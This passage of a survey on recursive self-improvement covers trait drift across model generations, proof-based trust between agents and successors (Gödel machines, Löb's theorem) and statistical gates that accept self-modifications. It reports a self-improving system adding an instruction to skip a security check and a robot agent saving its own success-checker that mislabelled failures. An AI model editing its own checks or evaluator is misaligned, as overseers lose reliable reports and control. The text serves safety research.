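The original models nearly always chose the operator, although an error rate of 4 percent would be large for a long chain. In another scenario, the same models had to decide whether the successor would keep their preferences or get different ones, and could not leave the choice to the operator. They passed on their own preferences 98 percent of the time. A system that does this also copies its flaws, which corresponds to an error factor of 1. These were multiple-choice answers about imagined situations, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so the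 results may not predict how a model would act when really building a successor.

### Measured drift over generations

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) measured how a trait changes when each model learns from its predecessor's outputs. They gave the first model one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, misanthropy or superstitious optimism, and another model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100. They counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth generation or later was at least 15 points above the first model's.

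When every generation started again from the original model and learned only from its predecessor's text, most traits faded or stayed the same. In experiments where the models wrote free-form documents, a trait grew stronger in 12 of 270 trials. Amplification could also depend on small changes in the training data. In one experiment with chat responses, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples but almost disappeared when it had learned from 26.

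Traits could keep growing, in some runs to an extreme, when each generation continued from its predecessor's weights and learned to prefer the predecessor's responses to the original model's. This could push the error factor above 1. Restarting from the original model mostly prevented such growth and usually kept the factor at or below 1.

These results are reassuring about accidental drift, but the largest model had only 32 billion parameters, and no system vetted the outputs between generations. The experiments also didn't test any protective trait. If a useful caution exists only in a predecessor's outputs, it may fade as easily as sycophancy does.

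Models that vet their own changes don't necessarily improve. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o modified itself over 101 rounds. A blind judge compared its accepted changes with the previous versions at 20 of these steps and detected no difference at any of them. The judge rated GPT-5.1's accepted changes as worse more often than better. The models had treated a single test conversation as decisive. Words expressing their core values persisted throughout, but a model can keep those words while its behavior changes.

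A program can get steadily worse even if every update passes a test that works perfectly. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this for tests with a time limit. Suppose a program solves 20 problems, all too slowly for the test, so its score is 0. Each update makes one solution fast enough to count and destroys another slow one. After ten updates, the score has risen to 10, but the program can solve only 10 problems. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

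Comparing each system only with its predecessor has a similar weakness. If a gate allows a 1 percent change per generation, the changes can add up to 50 percent over 50 generations without a rejection. *SAHOO* (2026) therefore measures drift from the initial model. This catches slow changes, but the measure is only as good as the initial model, and it also counts desirable changes as drift.

Some flaws pass from one system to its successors. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which contaminated test tasks led a self-improving system to add an instruction to skip a security check. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tests. Pu and colleagues also found that studies of systems that reuse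 their own improvement methods focus more on gains in ability than on whether safety constraints survive. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an open question whether protections last through long sequences of varied updates.

### Waiting before the next step

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a legal speed limit on such chains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Amodei considers it dangerous for AI systems to build their successors without human intervention and understanding.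 Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and that the 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. A wait gives people time to examine each new system before it influences the next. This lowers the per-step error if they find flaws that a quicker check would miss, but it does not help with flaws that no available test can detect.

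## Agents that must prove their successors safe

A proof can cover every case, including those nobody thought to test. Some researchers have therefore studied agents that change themselves, or hand over to a successor, only after proving that the result will be acceptable. The proof becomes difficult when the successor will also act on proofs.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. It starts with a proof searcher and an ordinary method for choosing actions. The axioms for its proofs describe the hardware, the initial code, the rewards and costs, and whatever is known about the environment. The program carries out a rewrite as soon as it proves that rewriting now will give a higher expected future reward than leaving the code unchanged.

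Leaving the code as it is includes continuing to search for other rewrites. Suppose the machine can expect a total reward of 100 if it never rewrites its code and 110 if it makes a particular rewrite, but 125 if it keeps searching, because it will probably find a better rewrite soon. It then can't prove that the first rewrite is worthwhile, so it keeps searching. Schmidhuber therefore calls the rewrites it carries out globally optimal, relative to its axioms and resources.

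Each proof covers the rest of the run, so the argument needs no induction over later rewrites. If the axioms are true, the guarantee holds even after a rewrite deletes the proof searcher. The guarantee is about expected reward, so it implies safety only if the reward function sufficiently penalizes everything unsafe.

The machine must ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful. Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove some true statements, and Schmidhuber notes that in some artificial environments the machine could never justify any rewrite. A proof is especially hard to find if the new program will make further rewrites based on its own proofs, because the machine has to show that those rewrites will be good before it can identify them.

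### Trusting proofs that nobody has seen yet

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem separately from the rest of the design in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). They called agents that approve very similar successors "tiling" agents, because the same pattern repeats from one agent to the next.

Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. Its proposed successor follows the same rule, also using T, but is faster, so the agent can't predict what the successor will do. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, compares this to the position of Deep Blue's programmers, who couldn't predict the chess computer's moves against Garry Kasparov but understood its search well enough to know that it would try to win.

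The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) presents work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent can reason abstractly and reliably about its future versions. In their model, one part of the agent suggests actions and another checks the proofs that come with them. A predecessor then has to understand only the checker, however complicated the part that suggests actions becomes.

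Let □P mean "T proves P". From the successor's design, the agent can prove, for every action b:

successor takes b → □(b is safe)

To approve the successor, it also needs:

□(b is safe) → b is safe

This seems harmless, since anyone who relies on T presumably believes that its theorems are true. But in 1955 Martin Löb proved that a system like T can prove such a statement only if it can already prove the conclusion. With ⊢ for "proves", Löb's theorem is:

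If T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

So if T could prove the missing line for every action, it would also prove that every action is safe, including blowing up the laboratory.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself. L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P", or □L → P, and Gödel's methods make it possible to write such a sentence in arithmetic. Assume that T ⊢ □P → P. We can then reason inside T:

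1. Suppose □L. Then T proves L, and therefore also proves □L → P.
2. T also proves □L, because T can verify any proof that exists in T.
3. From these two results, T proves P. So □L implies □P.
4. By assumption, □P implies P. So □L implies P.
5. This is exactly what L states, so we have proved L.
6. Since we have proved L in T, □L is true.
7. Steps 4 and 6 give P.

If P is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then □P → P amounts to "T is consistent". Löb's theorem then implies Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

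The obstacle applies when the agent knows a proof only by description, as it will with many of the proofs that a more capable successor relies on. An agent that has the full proof avoids the obstacle because it can follow the steps and reach the conclusion itself.

Someone who assumes that T proves only true statements can show by ordinary induction that every agent in the chain takes only safe actions. But the agents can't use this argument, because they can't prove the assumption in T. The Löbian obstacle therefore leads agents to reject safe successors, not to accept unsafe ones. According to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, an agent with a strict safety rule may want to destroy itself, because it can't prove that it will remain safe.

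*A simple model of the Löbstacle* shows how much depends on details. Agents act one after another. Each can quit, which ends the chain with no further payoff; explode, which gives a payoff of −10; or continue, which gives a payoff of 1 for the first agent, ½ for the second, ¼ for the third and so on. The first agent's goal is the total payoff. Each agent searches in a fixed order for proofs that an action achieves a certain payoff, and takes the first action for which it finds one.

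Suppose the second agent starts by looking for a proof that exploding gives more than −10. If arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists, so the second agent won't explode. But the first agent can't prove that arithmetic is consistent. The best payoff it can guarantee from continuing is 1 − 10 = −9, so it quits and gets 0 instead of a total close to 2.

Löb's theorem helps if every agent first looks for a suitable proof about continuing. In that case, T can prove that if it is provable that all agents continue, then they all do. By the theorem, T therefore proves that they all continue. So trust between identical agents can depend on the order in which they search for proofs.

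The problem also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if agents can form self-referential sentences. Many models in game theory and computer science use these logics. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the inconsistency.

### Giving each successor a weaker system

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker proof system. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, because T₁₀ assumes that everything T₉ proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses T₈. After ten approvals, the current agent uses T₀ and can't approve another successor in this way.

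A higher starting level only postpones the end, even with infinite ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past all finite ones. An agent at the first infinite level can trust every finite level, so it can choose a successor at level one billion. But it has to choose a particular level, and the countdown continues from there. Such a chain can be arbitrarily long but never infinite, according to a comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*.

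### The procrastination paradox

Now suppose that we had an infinite sequence of systems in which each one trusts the next, so that trust never ran out. The agents' goal is that one of them presses a button at some point. Each agent may press it now or leave it to its successor, as long as it proves that some agent will press it. The first agent can reason as follows:

- The successor will follow the same rule, so it will act only after proving that it or a later agent will press the button.
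- Whatever the successor proves is true.
- So some agent will press the button even if the first agent doesn't.

The first agent therefore does not press the button. Every later agent can reason the same way, so every check succeeds and nobody ever presses the button. The systems can be free of contradictions and still prove the false statement that somebody will press it.

*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a version with probabilities. It uses an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that use the device. Let Bᵢ be the probability the device gives that agent i or a later one presses the button. Agent i must press the button if Bᵢ₊₁ is below 1 and may do anything otherwise.

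If some Bᵢ were below 1, then Bᵢ₊₁ would be below 1 too, because a press by a later agent also counts towards Bᵢ. Agent i would then have to press the button, which would make Bᵢ equal to 1. This is a contradiction, so every Bᵢ must be 1. But then no agent has to press the button, so the device can assign probability 1 to a press that never happens.

"Some agent will press the button" is a liveness property, but the agents support it only with an invariant: at every moment, either the button is down or the current agent has a proof that some agent will press it. The agents can wait forever without violating this invariant, just as the lazy counter could stand still without violating any. Each agent's proof relies on the next agent having such a proof rather than on an actual press.

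A deadline solves the problem. If an agent must press the button by step 10, the agent at step 10 can't leave it to a successor, so every earlier agent can safely rely on that agent. A shrinking measure has the same effect without a fixed deadline. For example, each agent could pass on a smaller whole number than it received, and an agent that receives 0 must press the button.

The chain of weaker and weaker systems already contains such a counter. An agent that uses T₀ can't prove that a successor's proofs are reliable, so it has to press the button itself. The decline in strength therefore limits the length of the chain and also prevents endless procrastination.

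Another option is to create a deadline by making later presses worth less. Suppose a press at step t is worth 0.9ᵗ and each agent must guarantee a value of at least 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48, an agent must press by step 6.

Discounting doesn't suit every goal. In the comments on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one participant asks whether there is any length of time after which the end of a wonderful civilization would hardly matter. If there isn't, the agents shouldn't discount its survival. We saw a similar problem with discounted safety values, which could classify a car as safe because its crash was far enough in the future.

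Another commenter doubts that infinite problems like this deserve much attention, because real situations are finite. The reply is that a person immediately sees that pressing the button is the only way to be sure, so a formal system that doesn't reach this conclusion doesn't capture human reasoning.

### Remedies that still use proofs

Several proposals avoid the Löbian obstacle, the paradox or both. The table combines the results above with the comparison in *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*.

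| Proposal | Chain of trust | Avoids procrastination | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker successors | finite | yes | trust runs out |
| Marcello's Waterfall | infinite | no | an agent must modify itself at every step |
| Consistency Waterfall | infinite | yes | an agent must modify itself at every step |
| Parametric polymorphism | unlimited | yes | an agent trusts its copies for only some of its goals |

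Marcello's Waterfall is an infinite sequence of slightly different systems, each of which trusts the next. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that every agent in the 2013 constructions has at least a chosen level of deductive power, but says these constructions have a "nonstandard flavor".

The Consistency Waterfall requires the next system to be consistent, meaning free of contradictions, but doesn't require all its theorems to be true. Consistency is enough for safety properties if we can check each state by calculation. If a bad state occurred at step 50, the system could prove this by simulating the first 50 steps. If it had also proved that bad states never occur, it would contradict itself. So if a consistent system proves that bad states never occur, they never do. A false claim that somebody will eventually press a button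 leads to no such contradiction, because no single step refutes it.

Parametric polymorphism replaces the fixed level with an unspecified number κ. Roughly, an agent proves that its action keeps the world safe for κ more steps. One step later, only κ − 1 of those steps remain, so the agent needs less from its successor than it must prove for itself. The successor also reasons about an unspecified κ, so each agent can use the same written rule and no actual counter runs down. Someone who trusts the system can conclude that the chain is safe for any finite number of steps and therefore never reaches a bad state, but the agents themselves don't prove this stronger statement.

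They also can't conclude that an action is safe because a copy chose it. Suppose an agent facing a difficult decision sees an exact copy of itself choose an action in the same situation. The agent can prove that the copy takes only provably safe actions, but it can't conclude that this action is safe, so it has to repeat the copy's work. One commenter considers this caution correct. Otherwise, a reliable predictor could tell the agent that it was about to take some action, and the agent would conclude that the action was safe and take it, although nobody had checked.

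An agent can even have trouble trusting its own notes. If it proves a theorem, writes it in a notebook and reads the note a week later, it can infer that the theorem is provable but not that it is true. Nik Weaver suggested that the agent should be willing to act on "P is provable", or "it is provable that P is provable", as if it had proved P. This solves the notebook problem but not the problem with the copy, because the agent doesn't know how many layers of "it is provable that" the copy's proof involved.

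*Working through a small tiling result* instead changes what the agents have to prove. Each program is offered chocolate and may then accept another program as its successor. The aim is for every program in the chain to accept the chocolate. Call a program good if it accepts the chocolate and accepts only good successors. A program that accepts every successor it can prove good can't accept itself, because T would have to prove □(Y is good) → Y is good for every program Y, including those that refuse chocolate.

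The alternative is to call a program good if it accepts the chocolate and every successor it accepts is provably good in this new sense. To accept itself, the program now has to prove only that a provably good successor is provably good, which is trivial. Someone who trusts T can conclude that every program in the chain accepts the chocolate. The programs never derive this themselves, so the people who run them have to trust T. The new program still rejects some reasonable successors, such as one that accepts Y after proving that a proof of Y's goodness exists.

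### Probabilities instead of proofs

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed in 2013 that an agent can know its own probabilities almost exactly without contradiction. If it gives a statement a probability strictly between a and b, it can be certain that this probability lies between a and b.

The word "almost" is necessary because of sentences such as "the agent gives this sentence a probability below 50 percent". If the agent knew that it gave this sentence 40 percent, it would know that the sentence was true and should give it 100 percent. If it knew that it gave the sentence 60 percent, it would know that the sentence was false. The agent can give it exactly 50 percent without contradiction only if it is unsure whether its own probability is very slightly below that. It can still know, for example, that the value is between 49.999 and 50.001 percent.

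No computer can calculate these probabilities in practice. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* adds that the method is vulnerable to a probabilistic version of the procrastination paradox, and leaves open whether the method overcomes the Löbian obstacle.

In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction, a method that a computer can in principle run to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market of simple betting programs. The prices must not let any efficient program make unlimited profits over time at limited risk. As a result, the system learns to trust its future self. If it learns that it will later give a statement a probability of p, its current probability for that statement approaches p.

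This result holds only in the limit, and early probabilities can be almost anything. No finite series of bad predictions can refute it, just as no finite delay can break a promise to press a button someday. Sam Eisenstat later proved a limited tiling result for agents that use logical induction, but it covers only a fixed number of future steps. Each step's approximation becomes accurate at its own rate, and nothing guarantees that a growing number of them will be accurate at the same time.

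### Agents that see no reason to change themselves

Abram Demski, who has continued this research, wrote in *Seeking Collaborators* that he had lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem. He thinks it is better to prove safety properties of the whole system, under reasonable assumptions, than to have an agent prove that each of its actions is safe.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is. The agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify it. Suppose it could force its later self to respond to a certain situation with action a. In simplified form, their proof compares three values:

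value of forcing a ≤ value of the best response ≤ value of letting the later self choose

The comparison assumes that forcing a response is worth exactly as much as choosing it freely, which makes the first inequality true by definition. The second requires the agent to expect its later choice to be at least as good as the best response, without knowing what that response is. Demski and colleagues consider this a rather strong assumption and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

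They also have to assume that the agent's choices fit together. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice, and forgets the first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it believes its other choice is green with probability q, green is worth 10q and red is worth 5(1 − q). It therefore chooses red whenever q is below 1/3. It can then end up with $5 when it could have had $10, so it would have a reason to modify itself.

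*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption about how good later choices are. If the agent expects its later choice to fall short of the best one by at most ε, modifying itself can seem at most ε better than not doing so. The proof doesn't enlarge the error, but the limit applies to a single decision, so it doesn't show how errors add up over many decisions.

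These theorems show that an agent has no reason to abandon its way of making decisions, but they don't show that its decisions are safe. An agent with a harmful utility function could meet the same conditions and preserve that function just as reliably. The theorem also doesn't rule out modifications that the agent considers exactly as good as making no modification. It covers only modifications that change a single response and always succeed. According to *Understanding Trust: Project Update*, Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust*, instead assumes that every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning.

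## Statistical tests on self-modification

People can rarely prove that a change to a learning system is an improvement, but they can test whether it seems to be one. A gate can run the current system and the proposed version on the same new tasks and accept the change if the results are good enough. Such a test is sometimes wrong, and a system that keeps modifying itself will undergo it repeatedly.

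Suppose the old and new versions answer the same 100 new questions. On 80 of them, both are right or both are wrong. On the other 20, only the new version is right 15 times and only the old one is right 5 times. If the two were equally good, there would be about a 2.1 percent chance that the new version would be the one that is right on at least 15 of those 20. A gate with a 5 percent error rate therefore accepts the change.

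That 5 percent limits the error of a single test, and the chance of at least one error grows over a run of tests. If every proposal is useless and the tests are independent, the chance of accepting at least one can reach 87 percent after 40 tests. The limit also doesn't mean that 95 percent of accepted changes are improvements. If only 10 of 1,000 proposals are improvements, the gate may accept all 10 and about 50 of the useless ones, so most of the accepted changes are useless.

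### An error budget for unlimited tests

One solution is to make each test stricter than the last. If δ is the total risk we are willing to take, we can give test number k the error rate

α(k) = δ/[k(k + 1)].

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first n error rates add up to

δ × [(1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + … + (1/n − 1/(n + 1))] = δ × [1 − 1/(n + 1)].

The fractions in the middle cancel, so the total stays below δ for any number of tests. By the union bound, the chance of ever accepting a useless change is at most δ. With δ = 5 percent, the first test has an error rate of 2.5 percent, the tenth 0.045 percent and the hundredth 0.0005 percent. Tests that end in rejection also use up their share of δ.

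### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses such a budget in place of the formal proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required. Let U be a system's average score on a fixed range of tasks. A change counts as an improvement only if it raises U, so accepting a change that leaves U the same is an error. A valid certificate is a test that accepts a non-improving change with probability at most α(k), whatever happened before.

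The main theorem bounds the chance of ever accepting a non-improving change at δ, provided that the gate sets each α(k) before collecting the data for that test and the error rates add up to at most δ. The tests don't have to be independent. If U also stays fixed throughout and the system changes only when the gate accepts a change, then with probability at least 1 − δ every accepted change raises the value of U, and that value never falls. The theorem doesn't guarantee progress, since a gate that rejects every change also satisfies it.

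One of the certificates works like a series of bets, which lets the gate check the results as they arrive. The gate starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.2 whenever only the new version is right and by 0.8 whenever only the old one is. If the change is no improvement, the expected score never rises, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the score ever reaches 1/α(k) is at most α(k). For the first test with δ = 5 percent, the gate accepts at a score of 40. With 15 wins and 5 losses, the score is about 5, so the gate would need more data to accept the change.

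Wu and colleagues tested the method on a program that estimates areas under curves and can adjust its own precision. U was the share of 36 problems that the program solved to within 0.001. In each of 2,000 runs, the program proposed 40 changes, and a quick screen compared the program with and without each change on eight problems. One gate accepted every change that passed the screen, while two others required changes to be confirmed on up to 1,024 further comparisons.

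| Gate | Runs with a non-improving change | Problems solved at the end | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Confirmation, 5% error per test | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Confirmation, total budget of 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Without confirmation, 76.5 percent of runs included at least one change that made the program worse. Confirmation prevented this, but the experiment doesn't show that the total budget helped, because testing each change at the 5 percent level worked just as well with less data. When a solution had to be accurate to within 0.0001, the screen made no errors even without confirmation.

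In a second simulation, the budget did reduce the share of runs with an error, from between 3.4 and 4 percent to at most 0.2 percent. But nearly all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect, and it also blocked real improvements. In one setting where no change could improve the score by more than 0.10, the gate with a total budget accepted an average of 0.3 improvements per run, compared with 1.3 for the gate without one.

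The researchers also used the gate while training an image classifier. In 25,000 random draws from a set of images, the first proposed version was right when the old one was wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse happened 954 times, so the gate accepted the change. The next proposal had gained 0.4 points on the data used to develop it. On the new draws, it was right when the current version was wrong 401 times, and the reverse happened 405 times, so the gate rejected it.

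### Limiting the share of bad changes

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents a more permissive gate called TRUST. Under the method's assumptions, TRUST keeps the false evolution rate at or below a chosen limit q. This rate is the expected share of accepted changes that lower the score by at least a chosen tolerance ε.

The limit q again serves as a budget. Once the gate has accepted R changes, a test with error rate α uses α/(R + 1) of it. If the gate accepts the next change, it will have accepted at least R + 1, so a single bad change can add at most 1/(R + 1) to the share of bad ones. The amounts used add up to at most q, so the expected share of bad changes is also at most q. After nine acceptances, a test with an error rate of 10 percent uses 1 percentage point of the budget. Under the schedule δ/[k(k + 1)] with δ = 30 percent,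 the tenth test would have an error rate of 0.27 percent.

With δ = 5 percent, the Statistical Gödel Machine's guarantee allows up to 5 percent of runs to include non-improving changes, and it doesn't limit how many such changes those runs include or how much harm they do. The main experiments with TRUST used q = 30 percent and ε = 10 points. If every run accepted ten changes, TRUST's guarantee would allow an average of three per run to lose 10 points or more each, and the other seven to lose almost 10 points each.

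The actual results were much better than that. Two language models revised their own prompts, memory and workflows over 30 rounds on three benchmarks of questions and programming tasks. With a greedy gate, which accepts any change that scores higher, an average of 45.59 percent of accepted changes were not improvements, compared with 2.78 percent with TRUST. Both figures include changes whose losses were within the tolerance. The average final gain was 24.8 points with TRUST and 23.6 with the greedy gate.

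Most of the reduction in errors seems to come from testing each change properly rather than from the budget. PACE, a gate that tests each change without a total budget, had an even lower error share of 1.1 percent, but a smaller average gain of 22.4 points. Two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted only three changes in 60 runs. The experiments had only 200 validation examples per benchmark. Even using all 200 and allowing a 5 percent error rate, a simple test based on the range of possible scores accepts only changes with a measured gain above 17 points.

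### How tolerated losses add up

If a gate tolerates losses of up to 1 point, forty changes that each lose 0.5 points will pass and leave the system 20 points worse. No test has made an error, so a smaller error budget wouldn't help. Under TRUST's tolerance of 10 points, none of these changes would count as bad. Gao and colleagues also derive a limit on the total decline, but it adds up the tolerated losses, which could reach 300 points over 30 rounds. On a 100-point scale, such a limit may guarantee nothing.

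Medical researchers call this drift bio-creep. It can happen when they compare each new drug only with the latest approved one and accept it if it is not much worse. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same problem in diagnostic software. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting companies update such software under rules agreed in advance, without a new review each time.

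In the simulations, an update was acceptable if it lost no more than 5 points in either sensitivity (the share of sick people it detects) or specificity (the share of healthy people it clears), and improved at least one of them. A simulated manufacturer proposed updates that lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating which measure lost. Every update was acceptable compared with the previous version, but each pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so forty updates would lower both by 25 points.

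A gate that compared each update only with the latest approved version consistently let both measures decline. Gates that compared each update with every earlier approved version limited the decline. The second update, for instance, is worse than the original on both measures, so a correct test against the original rejects it. A gate that compares updates only with the original can let the software lose all the improvements it has made since. In a simulation where the proposals alternately got better and worse, this gate performed about as badly as approving everything.

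Requiring each version to be at most 5 points worse than the previous one doesn't limit the total decline, because losses can add up along the chain. To limit it for a chain of any length, each version must be at most 5 points worse than every earlier approved version, including the first.

Feng and colleagues point out another weakness in any limit on the share of bad approvals. A manufacturer could keep switching between two versions that are acceptable replacements for each other, and these harmless approvals would lower the share of bad ones. They therefore divide the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of versions that the gate has found to be strictly better. TRUST divides by all accepted changes, so a series of trivial changes can make its later tests more lenient.

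### What strictness costs

As the allowed error rate falls, a gate needs more data to recognize an improvement. For the simple test mentioned above, Wu and colleagues give a number of comparisons that is enough to accept an improvement of size μ with probability 1 − β:

n = (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

With an error budget of 5 percent, the first test needs about 9,500 comparisons to have a 90 percent chance of accepting a 5-point improvement, and the thousandth needs about 25,200. The number of comparisons less than triples even though the allowed error rate falls by a factor of 500,000. The size of the improvement matters more, since an improvement half as large needs four times as much data.

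If later tests can't use more data than earlier ones, the gate gradually stops accepting changes. If a new version wins 55 percent of comparisons and each test can use at most 512 comparisons, even the best possible test has a 62 percent chance of accepting it at the first test, 15 percent at the tenth and 4 percent at the fortieth. Wu and colleagues prove that with such a fixed cap and a finite total budget, the gate accepts only finitely many changes, even if the supply of real improvements is endless.

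Feng and colleagues avoid this by limiting bad approvals within a moving window. Once a test leaves the window, its share of the budget becomes available again. In their simulations, the gate allowed an expected 0.2 bad approvals per window of about 15 steps. The gate can keep approving improvements, but the limit grows to about two bad approvals over 150 steps.

The choice of test also affects how many updates are accepted. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two gates judged the same simulated updates. One, using a test based on the range of possible scores, accepted none, while the other, using a test that counts wins and losses, accepted 31.6 percent. In separate runs where each decision affected later learning, accepting every update worked better than using either gate.

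Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, derives a similar limit for classifiers that label each proposed change safe or unsafe. The theorem applies when safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features the classifier uses, so that any region of feature values containing safe changes also contains unsafe ones. If the classifier accepts a share δₙ of the unsafe changes at step n, it can accept at most a share C × δₙ^β of the safe ones, where C and β are constants and β is below 1.

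Suppose that each change gets a score following a bell curve, and that safe changes score one standard deviation higher on average than unsafe ones. Under the budget of 5 percent, the best classifier accepts 17 percent of safe changes at the first step, 1 percent at the tenth and 0.03 percent at the hundredth. Scrivens proves that the expected number of accepted improvements stays finite if the overlap is large enough and δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1, as the budget δ/[k(k + 1)] does.

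The theorem doesn't cover schedules such as 1/(n ln² n), which also have a finite total but fall more slowly. In principle, a classifier could use one to accept infinitely many improvements, but progress would still be slow. In the bell-curve example, a classifier with a total risk of 1 over a million steps could accept at most 87 safe changes, even if every proposal were safe. Scrivens compares this with 500,000 for an exact verifier, assuming the verifier can recognize half of all safe changes. The theorem also doesn't apply if safe and unsafe changes are perfectly separable, or if the gate can collect enough extra data at later steps to keep reducing the overlap.

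The proposed verifier starts from a system known to be safe by some margin m in a list of situations. If changing the parameters by a distance d alters the system's behavior by at most L × d, every change smaller than m/L is safe. For example, if a robot stays at least 2 meters from every obstacle and L is 10, any change of less than 0.2 is safe.

This proof covers only the listed situations, and L must be a true upper limit. The safe region also surrounds the original system, so repeated changes can't move beyond it unless someone verifies a new starting point. By the paper's formulas, the region for a language model with 7 billion parameters has room for only about two small training steps. In a test on the much smaller GPT-2, all 50 changes inside the region were safe. But Scrivens estimated L from samples, and "safe" meant only that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts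 text, didn't double.

Scrivens describes a system whose risks have a finite total as "almost surely safe", which normally means safe with probability 1, but a finite total doesn't guarantee that. If the risks at independent steps are 50 percent, 25 percent, 12.5 percent and so on, they add up to 1, and the chance of never failing is about 29 percent. In general, if the steps are independent and none is certain to fail, a finite total leaves a positive chance of no failure. If the total δ is below 1, this chance is at least 1 − δ, even if the steps are not independent. A finite total does guarantee, with probability 1, that the number of failures is finite, but a single failure may cause a catastrophe.

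### What the tests presuppose

The score must measure safety. Suppose a change makes a system 1 point more accurate but adds a catastrophic error in one case out of 10,000. A test with 25,000 cases would include two or three of these errors on average and count each as one more wrong answer, so the gate would probably accept the change. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't limit catastrophic losses. An average can also hide new failures on tasks the old version did well, so Luo and colleagues recommend checking each task separately.

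If developers try 20 useless changes on the same questions and submit only the best one, its score will be misleadingly high. So the system has to be fixed before the gate draws new data. TRUST reuses its 200 examples and corrects for the resulting bias. In one setting, the share of non-improving changes was 23 percent without the correction and 10 percent with it. The guarantee assumes that the correction is large enough, and Gao and colleagues offer no way to calculate the right size from the data.

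Conditions must also stay similar enough for the test to predict later performance. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier method by Feng and colleagues controls errors only if the data are independent and come from the same distribution throughout. Hospitals may treat different patients after an update, and a self-modifying system may change the situations it encounters.

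Finally, the system must not be able to change the checker. Luo and colleagues report a simulation in which a robot agent saved its own program for recognizing success. Of the 699 later attempts that the program classified as successful, about 91 percent had failed. That run had a final success rate of 4.6 percent, compared with 15.5 and 23.6 percent for two similar runs without the program. This can happen without any attempt to cheat, because a system that learns from falsely labeled successes will repeat the same mistakes.

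Luo and colleagues call for a source of judgments that the proposed update can't rewrite, such as separate physical trials, protected measurements or human review. Unlike Schmidhuber's machine, which can rewrite its own checker, the Statistical Gödel Machine can't change its evaluator, its access to test data, its certificate or its record of the error budget. Changing any of them requires a separate argument, because a certificate issued under the old rules doesn't show that the new rules are sound. A restart must not reset the count of tests, since this would renew the error budget.
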